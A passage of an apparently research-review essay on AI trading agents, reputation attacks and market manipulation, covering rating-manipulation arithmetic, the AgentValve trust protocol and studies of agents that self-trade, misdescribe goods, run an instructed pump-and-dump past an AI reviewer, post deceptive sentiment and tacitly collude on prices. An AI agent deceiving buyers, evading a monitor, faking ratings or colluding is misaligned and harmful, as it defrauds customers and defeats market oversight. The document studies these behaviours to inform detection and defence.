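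Apart from the problem with exchanges, a flag under this rule is reasonable evidence that reviewers aren't independent. Twenty wallets with one owner represent one opinion, whether or not it is honest. The last row of the table discards that opinion instead of counting it once, so it shows how many agents have ratings only from flagged reviewers, not how many have no valid ratings.

### Why averages fail when identities are free

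The reputation contract averages the scores of whichever reviewers the buyer's software selects. The standard warns against including every reviewer and leaves the selection to other services. Quicknode (2026), which runs a search site for the registry, gives less weight to scores from wallets with little history. This slows an attacker, who can still build up a history for each wallet, but it also gives less weight to scores from honest new customers.

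A plain average is especially easy to manipulate because the contract accepts scores as large as 10^38, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating can move the average to any target t. The rating needed is

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

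Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this, but not an attack with many wallets. Suppose ten honest customers each give a seller 20 out of 100 for bad data, and the seller then adds false ratings. The last column caps each reviewer at one rating, the average of all the ratings they gave.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Mean with a cap per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest reviewers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
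| The same ten, and one false reviewer who gives a score of 10,000 | 927 | 20 | 927 |
| The same ten, and one false reviewer who gives a score of 100 a hundred times | 93 | 100 | 27 |
| The same ten, and one hundred false reviewers who each give a score of 100 once | 93 | 100 | 93 |

Using the median rating protects against a single absurd score, and capping each reviewer's influence protects against one who votes a hundred times. Neither method, alone or combined, works against ratings from a hundred separate wallets. At the median cost per rating on Base, those hundred ratings would cost 27 cents. Eleven ratings, costing 3 cents, would be enough to move the median score to 100.

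Most attacks on real agents would need even fewer ratings, because most agents have only a few. On all three chains, one more perfect score would raise the typical rated agent's average to 90. Raising a score on Base therefore costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent with traceable x402 income there had received far more, $0.70, though past income is only a rough guide to what a fraud could earn.

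Any rule that gives each wallet equal weight has this weakness. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each funder's influence instead. In the example, this would bring the score back down to 27 if the hundred false wallets share a funder and the honest customers don't. If all ten honest customers withdrew their first coins from one exchange, their ratings would count as a single rating and the score would be 60. The seller could also withdraw coins from exchanges to blend in with honest customers.

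Requiring proof of payment would offer limited protection, because a seller who buys from itself gets the money back. Another proposal, from the *ERC-8004* thread, would make every agent deposit money that it would lose after a proven failure. An attacker with ten thousand fake agents would then need ten thousand deposits, which raises the cost of an attack. However, somebody would have to judge disputes, and honest newcomers would have to lock up money too.

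### Limiting the money at risk

The protocol in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with dishonest sellers, however many identities those sellers create. It does this without separating real ratings from false ones.

Agents in this system extend trust to one another in amounts of money, called capacity. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of trust lead from the buyer to the seller with enough unused capacity to cover the price. The contract reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the result:

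- After a positive report, the contract releases the capacity and adds the price to the buyer's direct trust in the seller.
- After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, it releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- After a negative report, it permanently removes the capacity.

To state the bound, divide the agents into an honest group H and a dishonest group A. Let C(H, A) be the total capacity that members of H extend directly to members of A. If F is the most that honest buyers could lose at a given moment, then

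F ≤ C(H, A).

Every chain of trust from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must cross from H to A somewhere, and the payment reserves its full value at that crossing. Two payments can't reserve the same capacity at once, so the total value of the payments at risk can't exceed the combined capacity of all the crossings.

If two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to members of the dishonest group, honest buyers together can have at most $20 at risk. That limit stays the same even if the dishonest group adds thousands of identities and declares unlimited trust among them. The hundred false reviewers in the rating example would not help the seller unless an honest agent trusted one of them.

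The protocol also doesn't use timing, repetition or shared funding, so it wouldn't penalise the honest testing company for using 20 wallets. It treats an automated agent like any other and rejects payments only where trust is too low.

No one trusts a new seller, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the system starts with a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots. A newcomer can buy capacity from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. An agent that pays $10 for the chance to steal $10 can therefore at best break even on its first theft.

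### Tests of AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on an artificial network and on a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions. They added up to 10,000 Sybil identities and compared AgentValve with two policies that set payment limits by the number of positive ratings or the reported value of past purchases. Increasing the number of identities from one to 10,000 multiplied the money at risk by 10,000 under both policies but didn't change it under AgentValve.

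This confirms that the protocol behaves as the proof requires. It is not independent evidence about fraud in a real market, because Zhang and colleagues designed the two rival policies to add the same allowance for each new identity.

The experiments are more informative about how often the protocol would block honest buyers. On the Ethereum network, Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each. Even with the loosest limits on the length and number of chains, only 50 went through. Another 44 failed because there was too little trust between buyer and seller by any route, and 6 failed because of the limits. In denser artificial networks, the same limits let nearly every payment through. The protocol would therefore block honest payments most often in a young market, where few agents have dealt with one another.

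Network fees are another obstacle. The simplest AgentValve payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, while the average x402 payment that Jin and colleagues counted on Base was worth $0.055. Running the check could cost more than the purchase, unless the protocol moved to a cheaper blockchain.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage by filing false complaints that remove trust between honest agents. The protocol limits the damage in proportion to what these buyers have paid honest sellers. If chains can have at most ten links, each dollar paid can remove no more than nine dollars of capacity. But a refund returns the money without removing the trust the payment created, so the attack may cost less than the amount paid.

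The bound's main weakness is that it covers the money at risk at one moment, not losses over time. A seller can do honest work for a while, collect positive reports and then cheat once for a much larger amount. It can also cheat repeatedly if buyers don't notice. If a buying agent accepts fabricated data and files no complaint, the capacity returns after the deadline and the seller can use it for the next fraud. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest different deadlines for different services. A longer deadline gives the buyer more time to discover fraud, but ties up trust that honest agents need for other payments.

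## Experiments on AI agents that self-trade or deceive

Defences such as AgentValve assume that some agents are dishonest but don't explain how they become so. Experiments in controlled markets can help explain this.

The meaning of an experiment's result depends on what the researchers told the agents to do. If they told an agent to deceive, the result shows what a dishonest operator could do with it. If they gave it only a profit goal and cheating happened to be profitable, the result is a better guide to how agents behave when their owners never asked for fraud. Sometimes an agent makes an improper trade by mistake.

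### Self-matches by accident

Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 two honest jobs in TradeGauntlet, their simulated order book. One was to buy 40 lots (units of the asset) cheaply, and the other was to make a market without ever holding or owing more than 30 lots. The markets were difficult, with other traders' orders drying up, a trend reversing or the price jumping. Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about conduct. In some sessions, a program checked each order before it reached the book. It rejected any that would trade against the model's own resting orders and limited how much the model could offer and at how many prices.

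All the self-matches came from market making, and none happened while a model was buying. For example, a model may have an offer to sell at 101 when the price jumps. If it then bids 102 without cancelling the old offer, the exchange matches the bid with the cheapest offer available, which may be the model's own. Nandi and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step thinking, which may have made such mistakes more common.

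The last column of the table counts the lots a model both bought and sold in a session, a measure of how well it did its job.

| Model | Reminder | Order check | Sessions | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | No | 30 | 10 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | 30 | 2 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes | 30 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Yes | 30 | 0 | 18.7 |
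| Haiku 5.5 | No | No | 120 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | 120 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | 120 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | 120 | 0 | 10.5 |

The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matching, and when Nandi and colleagues compared sessions in the same market conditions, they found no clear drop in its trading. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder. For Haiku, the reminder had no detectable benefit and reduced trading by 2.8 lots a session, or roughly a fifth. The exact rates are uncertain because each row of Sonnet results covers only 15 different market paths and the experiment tested only one wording of the reminder.

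The order check made self-matches impossible, so the zeros in those rows are not evidence of better conduct. Sonnet still submitted 16 orders that would have matched its own quotes, and the check rejected them. Completed trades alone would wrongly suggest that the agent had stopped crossing its own quotes, because these attempts appear only in the log of rejected orders.

The check reduced Sonnet's trading by 3.2 lots a session, or about 15%. Most of this reduction probably had little to do with self-matches, because 63 of the 89 orders the check rejected broke the limit on the number of prices the model could quote. A check that only blocked self-matches might reduce trading much less, but the experiment didn't include one.

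These accidents matter for the Mt. Gox study, which treated every self-match as a wash trade. If honest agents cross their own quotes in a third of twelve-minute sessions, a count of self-matches may depend more on how many of these agents an exchange has than on how much of its volume is fake. Orders can also meet by accident when one person runs agents in two accounts. The owner may have a legal duty to prevent this, but either way the record will look like a deliberate wash trade. TradeGauntlet tests only one account, so it can't show how often this would happen.

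Nandi and colleagues also ran automated searches, which found manipulative order patterns that none of their fixed rules detected. A statistical detector trained on patterns of this kind caught them all. They had set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the honest sessions used in training. On new sessions by five honest programs, it flagged 15 of 500, or 3%, but all 15 were among the 100 sessions by a large market maker that replaces its quotes often. In a market full of agents that behave like this market maker, the false-positive rate would be closer to 15% than to 3%. A simpler test, the ratio of orders and cancellations to completed trades, did worse, flagging 22 of the market maker's 100 sessions.

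### Needless trading in live markets

The DX Research Group, which runs trading agents for the public, has published records of two deployments in which agents traded with their users' money for weeks. A twelve-minute simulation can't show how agents behave under those conditions.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,505 agents traded 12 meme coins for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put in real money, set five sliders for things like risk and trading activity, and wrote instructions, but they couldn't choose individual trades. Every swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought a coin and sold it back at the same price lost about 4.5% of what it spent.

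Even with that fee, agents in the pre-launch tests traded for no good reason. Some treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again. Some were allowed to put up to 33% of their money in a coin, but treated that limit as a target and kept adjusting their holdings towards it every few minutes. In one test, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with a rule they had invented. Barton and colleagues reduced this to 3% by rewriting the prompt, mainly by telling the agents that earlier decisions were context and not precedent. To stop agents trading at regular intervals, they banned fixed schedules and removed repetitive entries from the agents' memory.

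*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to August 2026, with a gap in the spring. The second deployment traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Most accounts used pretend money at live prices. Users could again set how often their agent should trade, but agents routinely followed their written strategies instead and traded far more often than the setting specified. In the earlier deployment, agents had mostly followed the setting. At its lowest level, they traded on 1.51% of their turns, rising to 3.95% when their written instructions urged them to trade.

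The second group of agents had lost $217,000 by late July, most of it unrealized. Fees accounted for only about a third of the loss, which would have been $148,000 without them. Positions held for less than an hour typically lost money, while those held for more than a day typically gained.

Neither paper tested for wash trading. Losses and excessive trading don't show that an agent traded with itself or with another account of the same owner. The data are also poorly suited to detecting it, because the meme coins traded through liquidity pools, where no trade had a second trader to identify, and the simulated trades never reached a market.

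The record is more useful as a sample of behaviour that detectors could mistake for fake activity. Tests that look for accounts acting together would find many trades to flag. On the third day of the first deployment, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought a coin called FEET within an hour. In another episode, agents made 438 sales of one coin, typically less than ten seconds apart. In addition, 92.9% of trades happened in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same coin.

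The agents could not communicate, but they ran on the same model and read the same market data, and each purchase made a coin look more popular to the next agent. A test that treats simultaneous activity as a sign of a single operator could therefore group hundreds of customers together. The rules allowed one agent per wallet, not per person, so some agents may still have shared an owner.

### Misconduct on instruction

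In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) assigned roles on a virtual exchange to ten agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They instructed the "whale", a very large investor, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. They instructed the promoter to buy in, drum up enthusiasm and sell early. Three other agents played small investors who trust confident posts. The prompts set these aims, but the agents chose their own orders, messages and timing.

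Li and colleagues ran the market eight times, for 72 rounds each. In four runs, another AI model reviewed every financial request before it reached the exchange and marked it as allowed, flagged or blocked. Flagged requests still reached the exchange. The following episode, involving a token called MOON, happened in one of these four runs.

| Round | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whale launches MOON, keeps 35 million tokens and privately asks the promoter to build "community momentum" | Flagged |
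| 2 | The promoter buys 0.95 million, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise and privately plans to sell in round 5 | Flagged |
| 2 | A small investor buys 1.77 million, citing the promoter | Allowed |
| 3 | The whale and the promoter try to sell, and announce sales that never went through | Both blocked |
| 3 | The small investor sells half its tokens | Flagged |
| 49–52 | The whale tries to sell once a round | Blocked four times |
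| 53 | The whale tries again and ends the round with no tokens | Flagged |

The reviewer suspected nearly every step of the scheme but didn't stop it. It flagged the launch and the promoter's purchase as pump-and-dump, but flags had no consequences. Each block applied to only one request. When the whale tried again after four blocks in a row, the reviewer labelled the request liquidity exploitation and flagged it instead of blocking it.

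The reviewer also had access to only a few of an agent's own earlier messages, and not to the agent's role, its inbox or what the others had written, so it couldn't link the whale's private request to the promoter's public forecast. Messages needed no approval, so the two could keep advertising after their sales were blocked. The reviewer even labelled the small investor's sale as pump-and-dump, as it did the organisers' sales.

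A check of whole episodes would need to record blocked requests and follow the asset across accounts. This is like moving from testing single trades to tracing who trades with whom, except that the check would also cover messages. Li and colleagues didn't build such a check, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work or how many honest groups it would flag.

The harm in this episode is also unclear. The records show balances only at the end of each round, so they don't prove that the whale's last request emptied its account. The small investor had $8,990 in cash before buying and $9,130 after selling half its tokens, so it may have come out ahead. The reviewer may still have limited the whale's profits. In the rising market, the whale gained 5.2% and 8.5% in the two runs with a reviewer, and 28.0% and 65.1% in the two without. Two runs of each kind are too few to show that the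 reviewer caused the difference.

The reviewer labelled 745 requests as wash trading and blocked only 30 of them, compared with 207 of the 452 it labelled as pump-and-dump. Nobody checked the labels against the trades, so the agents may not have made 745 wash trades. The experiment also required at least one financial request each round, which encourages pointless activity.

The study shows that a model will carry out such a scheme in a simulated market, but not that agents would invent it, because the prompts prescribed the scheme and even gave MOON as an example. By contrast, when Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet 5.5 for a spoofing schedule that would escape surveillance, it declined in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The difference could come from the model or from the prompt, since Nandi and colleagues asked outright for a way around the rules, while the other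 study assigned roles. An operator whose model refuses can also use an ordinary script.

### One seller with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve AI sellers and twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest party ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts under false identities. All of its cars were poor, but it advertised them as better ones, using a different writing style for each account. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a false seller's rating fell below 0.3, the party dropped that account and opened a new one, which started at 0.8.

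When three of the twelve sellers were false, they took less than 5% of revenue, whichever of three leading models did the buying. When nine were false, they took between 10% and 17%, still far less than their three-quarters share of the accounts, so the buyers avoided most of the bad cars. Bids fell from about ten a round to six as the number of false sellers rose from three to nine. Karten and colleagues attribute the fall to buyers passing on suspicious listings, but buyers also had only three honest sellers left to buy from.

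A more sceptical prompt listed typical prices for each level of quality, warned that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and told buyers to compare the description with the price, the rating and their own past purchases. With six false sellers in the market, the prompt cut their share of revenue by about 30% without much effect on the amount of trading.

Training made less difference. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on a small buyer model with 9 billion parameters. Its detection rate for false sellers rose from 88% to 92%. But the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, so the gain may be mostly noise, though the task also got harder as the number of false sellers rose. Only one of the twelve buyers was trained, so the result doesn't show how much revenue false sellers would lose if all of them were.

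These buyers rejected bad listings one by one, without needing to work out that several sellers had the same owner. This is useful against fraud in goods whose quality becomes clear after delivery. It wouldn't expose accounts that trade with one another to inflate volume, because those trades leave no customer disappointed.

### Misconduct that pays

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let the sellers decide whether to cheat. In each run, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The market's rules fixed the prices, and buyers learned a product's quality only after paying.

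| What the seller makes | What it advertises | Cost | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $8 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $2 | $8 | $6 |

Each seller had $18 to spend per round and could earn $16 from four honestly described high-quality products or $54 from nine misdescribed ones. Buyers bought everything on offer. Under the prompt, profit was the sellers' only goal and they could advertise any quality they liked. Its worked examples included selling misdescribed products. The prompt did not order sellers to lie, but it came close to permitting it.

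Lei and colleagues measured sellers' intentions by interviewing each seller outside the market in every round. When asked to imagine that the current round was the last, sellers always said they would switch to low quality. In 63.4% of answers, sellers said they would reset their identity to escape bad reviews, and in 43.4% they said they would sell low quality at the start, before buyers knew them.

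The wording of the questions explains some of this. Each had two options, one exploitative and one honest. In the question about resetting, every seller read that it had many bad reviews from its own past fraud, whether or not this was true. Sellers also had to say whether they would cut their prices to build a reputation, although the market didn't let them set prices. The answers show what GPT-4o picks in a described situation, but are weaker evidence that a seller had such a plan before anyone asked.

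The sellers' actions were milder. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run, out of 100 seller decisions, though the rules allowed resets only from a certain round onwards. A seller that cared only about profit would have misdescribed every unit it listed, but these sellers misdescribed 26.2%. In a second set of runs, again with ratings as the only safeguard, they misdescribed about 13%.

The last round offers the most direct comparison between what sellers said in interviews and what they did. Sellers could see which round they were in and how many there were. If they had all done what they said, none would have made high-quality goods in round ten. Yet in the second set of runs, sellers listed an average of at least 13 genuine high-quality units in every round, including the last. An investigator who relied on the interviews would have overestimated the cheating, at least for this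 model.

Lei and colleagues tested financial pressure by posting messages to sellers about higher fees, a price war or an overdue loan. Sellers misdescribed fewer than 10 units per run, compared with 45.8 in the second set of runs. But sellers could also talk to one another in the pressure runs, so the messages may not have caused the difference.

A change in the payoffs had a clearer effect. Lei and colleagues let sellers stake $8 on the claim that a product was of high quality, and a buyer who had received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller's expected profit from it is

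6 − 8p.

This is less than the $4 from honest selling whenever p is above one in four. The number of misdescribed units fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Some remained partly because sellers could make false claims without staking anything on them. The scheme works because the deceived buyer knows what arrived and has a reason to complain. Wash trading has no such buyer, so neither this scheme nor the sceptical car buyers would do anything to stop it.

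### A pump-and-dump that nobody planned

Unlike the sellers in that market, who were told how to cheat, the trading program in Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) discovered a form of deception by trial and error. His conference paper on the subject, *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, followed in November 2025.

The market was a simulation that replayed real orders from the Nasdaq stock exchange. About every 30 seconds, the trading program went through these steps:

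1. It read the order book and its own holdings.
2. It chose how many shares to buy or sell, and a mood between −1 (extremely negative) and 1 (extremely positive).
3. A small language model received the latest orders and the chosen mood, and wrote a social media post about the stock.
4. The program received a reward equal to the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of recent posts and bought if they were mostly positive or sold if they were mostly negative. The first program learned to raise its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts.

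Nobody had told either part of the agent to mislead anyone. The trading program's only goal was profit, and it treated the mood of the posts as another setting to adjust, unconnected to any forecast. The language model wrote in whatever mood it received and had no information about the program's holdings. An investigator searching the prompts would find no instruction to deceive, and would need to examine the pattern of posts and trades to see what was happening.

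The market's design did make this discovery easy, because Byrd gave the program control over the tone of its posts and built a trader that acted on them. The program also had little trading skill to use instead. In tests without posts, its average result was negative for five of nine securities when it traded on data it hadn't trained on. The experiment doesn't show whether a program would find the same trick in a market with many sceptical readers.

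### The missing experiment on volume rewards

None of these studies tested whether agents rewarded for trading volume would fake it without being told to. Byrd's program and the sellers in the e-commerce market cheated for profit, but they had nothing to gain from trading with themselves. The agents in TradeGauntlet did trade with themselves, but had no incentive to do so. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that algorithms in simulated markets also find ways to collude on prices. Such collusion does not require fake trades.

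The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could give one group of market-making agents two accounts each and a small rebate for volume, and give a second group the same setup without the rebate, never mentioning wash trading to either. The second group's rate of trades between an agent's own accounts would show how often such trades happen by accident, and any excess in the first group would measure the effect of the rebate. The agents' logs could help distinguish deliberate wash trades from mistakes, though the interviews with GPT-4o suggest that researchers should give more weight to what agents do than to how they answer questions.

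The same experiment could test the detectors, because the researcher would know who owned each account. Researchers had to infer ownership in the studies of Polymarket and x402 payments. Running the counterparty scores or the value closure test on the group without a rebate would show how often these methods flag honest AI agents.

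## Experiments and theory on collusion between trading agents

Tacit collusion leaves none of the traces of a wash trade, because the trades are real and the colluding agents have different owners. Counterparty scores would not detect two market makers that both keep their spreads wide, because they trade with customers and not with each other. The value closure test would not detect them either, because the customers never get their money back. Evidence of collusion has to come from how the agents respond to each other, and above all from what one would do if the other cut its price.

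### A market with two sellers

Suppose two agents with different owners sell similar data feeds to other agents. Serving a call costs each seller 2 cents. Some customers prefer one feed to the other, so a seller that cuts its price wins over some of its rival's customers but not all of them. Each day, seller i sells

q_i = 14 − 2p_i + p_j

thousand calls, where p_i is its own price in cents and p_j is its rival's.

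| What happens | Prices (cents) | Seller 1's daily profit | Seller 2's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 6 and 6 | $320 | $320 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | 8 and 8 | $360 | $360 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 6.5 and 8 | $405 | $270 |
| Seller 2 matches the cut | 6.5 and 6.5 | $337.50 | $337.50 |

At 6 cents, the sellers are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only its own price. Their combined profit is highest at 8 cents. But if seller 2 charges 8 cents, seller 1 can earn an extra $45 that day by charging 6.5, so the high price won't last unless something deters undercutting.

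A price war can do so. If both sellers charge 6 cents for a while after any undercut, the undercutter loses $40 a day compared with the joint-profit price. One day of this doesn't quite cancel the $45 gain, but two days do. If the war lasts forever, and a seller values a dollar tomorrow at δ dollars today, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

45 ≤ 40 × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which means δ must be at least 0.53. Sellers that care only about today will undercut whatever the threat.

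When the threat works, neither seller has to carry it out, so the record shows only two sellers charging 8 cents day after day. That pattern could also have an innocent explanation. If each call cost 5 cents to serve instead of 2, 8 cents would be the competitive price. Or each agent might charge four times its cost and ignore its rival.

A seller's response to an undercut is more informative, but an honest seller also lowers its price when a rival does. In this market, a seller that maximises today's profit lowers its price by a quarter of a cent for each cent its rival cuts, so a price cut counts as punishment only if it is larger than that.

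### Traders who hold back

In a securities market, traders can collude by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this among speculators who know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does. The more they buy, the closer the price moves to the true value, and the less profit remains for any of them.

In a simplified version, two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each maximises its own profit, each buys 400 shares. The price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a share, or $1,600. If both buy only 300, each earns $1,800. But if one buys 300, the other can buy 450 and earn $2,025, leaving the first with $1,350. These four profits are in the same proportions as the data sellers' profits, so the temptation to cheat is the same.

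Cheating is harder for speculators to spot than for the data sellers, who can see each other's prices. A speculator sees only the price of the asset, which also moves when other people trade. The model in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) includes noise traders, whose orders have nothing to do with the asset's value. If the price rises by $7.50 instead of the expected $6, the other speculator may have cheated, or noise traders may have bought. The model also has investors who ignore information and buy more when the price is low, and a market maker who sets the price.

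Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the table with the result. The programs could not communicate, and their only memory of the market was the previous period's price and asset value. They still earned higher profits than they would have under competition, in two ways.

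The programs learned to punish cheating when there was little noise and the investors who ignore information strongly influenced the price. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level it would reach if they all did so. When it strayed too far, they all traded aggressively for a time, which lowered everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders could sustain collusion in this way, but only in markets of this kind. The price has to reveal cheating, and the traders' own orders must not move it so much that little profit is left. Collusion of this kind therefore fails when a lot of noise hides cheating or when prices follow the asset's value so closely that there is little profit to protect.

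In those other markets, the programs held back because of a learning bias. Aggressive orders bring larger gains and losses when noise moves the price. After an unlucky loss on an aggressive order, a program lowers that order's figure in the table and stops using it, so no later results correct the figure. After a lucky gain, it keeps using the order, and later results correct the figure. Figures that are too low therefore last longer than figures that are too high, and the programs become cautious. Because they all have the same bias, they trade much as a cartel would, although none of them threatens the others. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

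Reducing noise strengthens collusion based on punishment and weakens collusion based on the bias. Giving future profits more weight also strengthens the first kind but hardly affects the second. Goldstein reports that in the simulations profits were high when noise was either low or high, but not in between.

A separate experiment confirms that the bias can arise without a threat of punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained Q-learning programs in a similar market and found that they held back 86% as much as a cartel would. When Tran and Yu forced one program to trade more aggressively, its rival didn't react and the forced program gained. Programs that ignored the future, and so couldn't be deterred by punishment, held back even more. With little noise, rivals did react, but cheating was still profitable. These results don't contradict Dou and colleagues,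 because the market had no investors who ignore information, and in their theory punishment can't sustain collusion without such investors.

Dou and colleagues gave all the speculators in their simulations the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that no firm would switch to a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow until competition had removed the profits. That argument is weak because a firm with a better algorithm profits until the others catch up, just as seller 1 profits until seller 2 responds. Something would still have to deter firms from upgrading.

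Goldstein argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, have no awareness of being in a laboratory. But what an algorithm learns depends on its rivals, its costs and how many mistakes it can make, all of which differ between a simulation and a real market. Dou and colleagues themselves present their study as a qualitative proof of concept.

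### Planning ahead to exploit trend followers

In later work with the same co-authors, Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studied learning programs that can also plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the research to a general audience in October. The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. The programs learned to exploit them:

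1. The asset's true value rises.
2. The speculators buy together and push the price above that value.
3. Trend followers see the price rising and buy too.
4. The speculators sell to them, and the price falls back to the true value.

This form of collusion is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator gains by selling before the others. If the price never gets that high, a speculator that cheats has little profit to lose. When trend following was strong, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more complex version of the price triggers described above. This made the market more volatile.

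Byrd's program also learned to pump and dump, but it acted alone and left misleading posts as evidence. In this case there are no posts, and the record shows several firms buying on good news and later taking profits. Honest agents can trade the same way, and Barton and colleagues' meme-coin agents bought at the same time without communicating, so simultaneous trading is weak evidence of a joint plan.

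### Language models as sellers

The best-known experiment on collusion between algorithms is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its Q-learning sellers kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a while and then gradually returning to cooperation. Some economists doubted that firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training. Large language models (LLMs) don't need such training for this task, since a firm can simply instruct one to set prices.

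In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Each was told to maximise long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. The prompt didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

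Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. The first stressed that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The agents given the first prompt already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from the prompts' emphasis.

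High prices alone don't show that the agents were following a strategy, so Fish and colleagues first looked for evidence in what the agents wrote. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. The researchers then reset the market to earlier points, replaced an agent's notes with one of these warnings, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge, so concern about price wars does influence the agents, but only slightly.

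They also fitted the relation

p_i(t) = a + γ × p_i(t−1) + δ × p_j(t−1) + error,

where p_i(t) is a seller's price in period t, p_j is its rival's price, and δ now measures the response to the rival and not patience. The estimates of δ were positive, so sellers lowered their prices after a rival's cut, as punishment would require. But the honest seller in the data-feed example also follows a quarter of each cut, so a positive δ can't establish punishment.

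The size of the effect depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again produced higher prices, which were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly price in only about 5%. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. However, Fish and colleagues found results similar to their original ones with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

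### More sellers and different sellers

Competing firms may differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much of the price increase remains when agents differ in these ways. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The prompt made an agent patient or shortsighted by telling it to maximise profit over a long or short period.

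| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two shortsighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one shortsighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
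| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |

Collusion should get harder as the number of sellers grows, yet the markup rose from 22% with two sellers to 36% with three. This could happen without tighter collusion, because the competitive price falls as sellers join, which leaves more room above it. In a market of the kind Fish and colleagues used, the price that maximizes joint profit is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. The markup clearly declines with four or five sellers.

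The results for mixed pairs fit the theory of threats. In the data-feed example, a seller with a δ of 0.4 would undercut at once, however patient its rival was. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a cut. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learning program disrupts collusion because it can't interpret the prices an LLM uses to signal cooperation. A difference in model size had almost no effect, although prices took longer to settle. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one.

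Different models can still collude. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four sellers compete for 200 periods, using cheap models from four companies. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximized joint profit was 2.05. The table's second column shows how far average profits rose from the competitive level (0%) toward the joint-profit maximum (100%).

| Models running the four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs with stable prices, out of 20 |
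|---|---|---|---|
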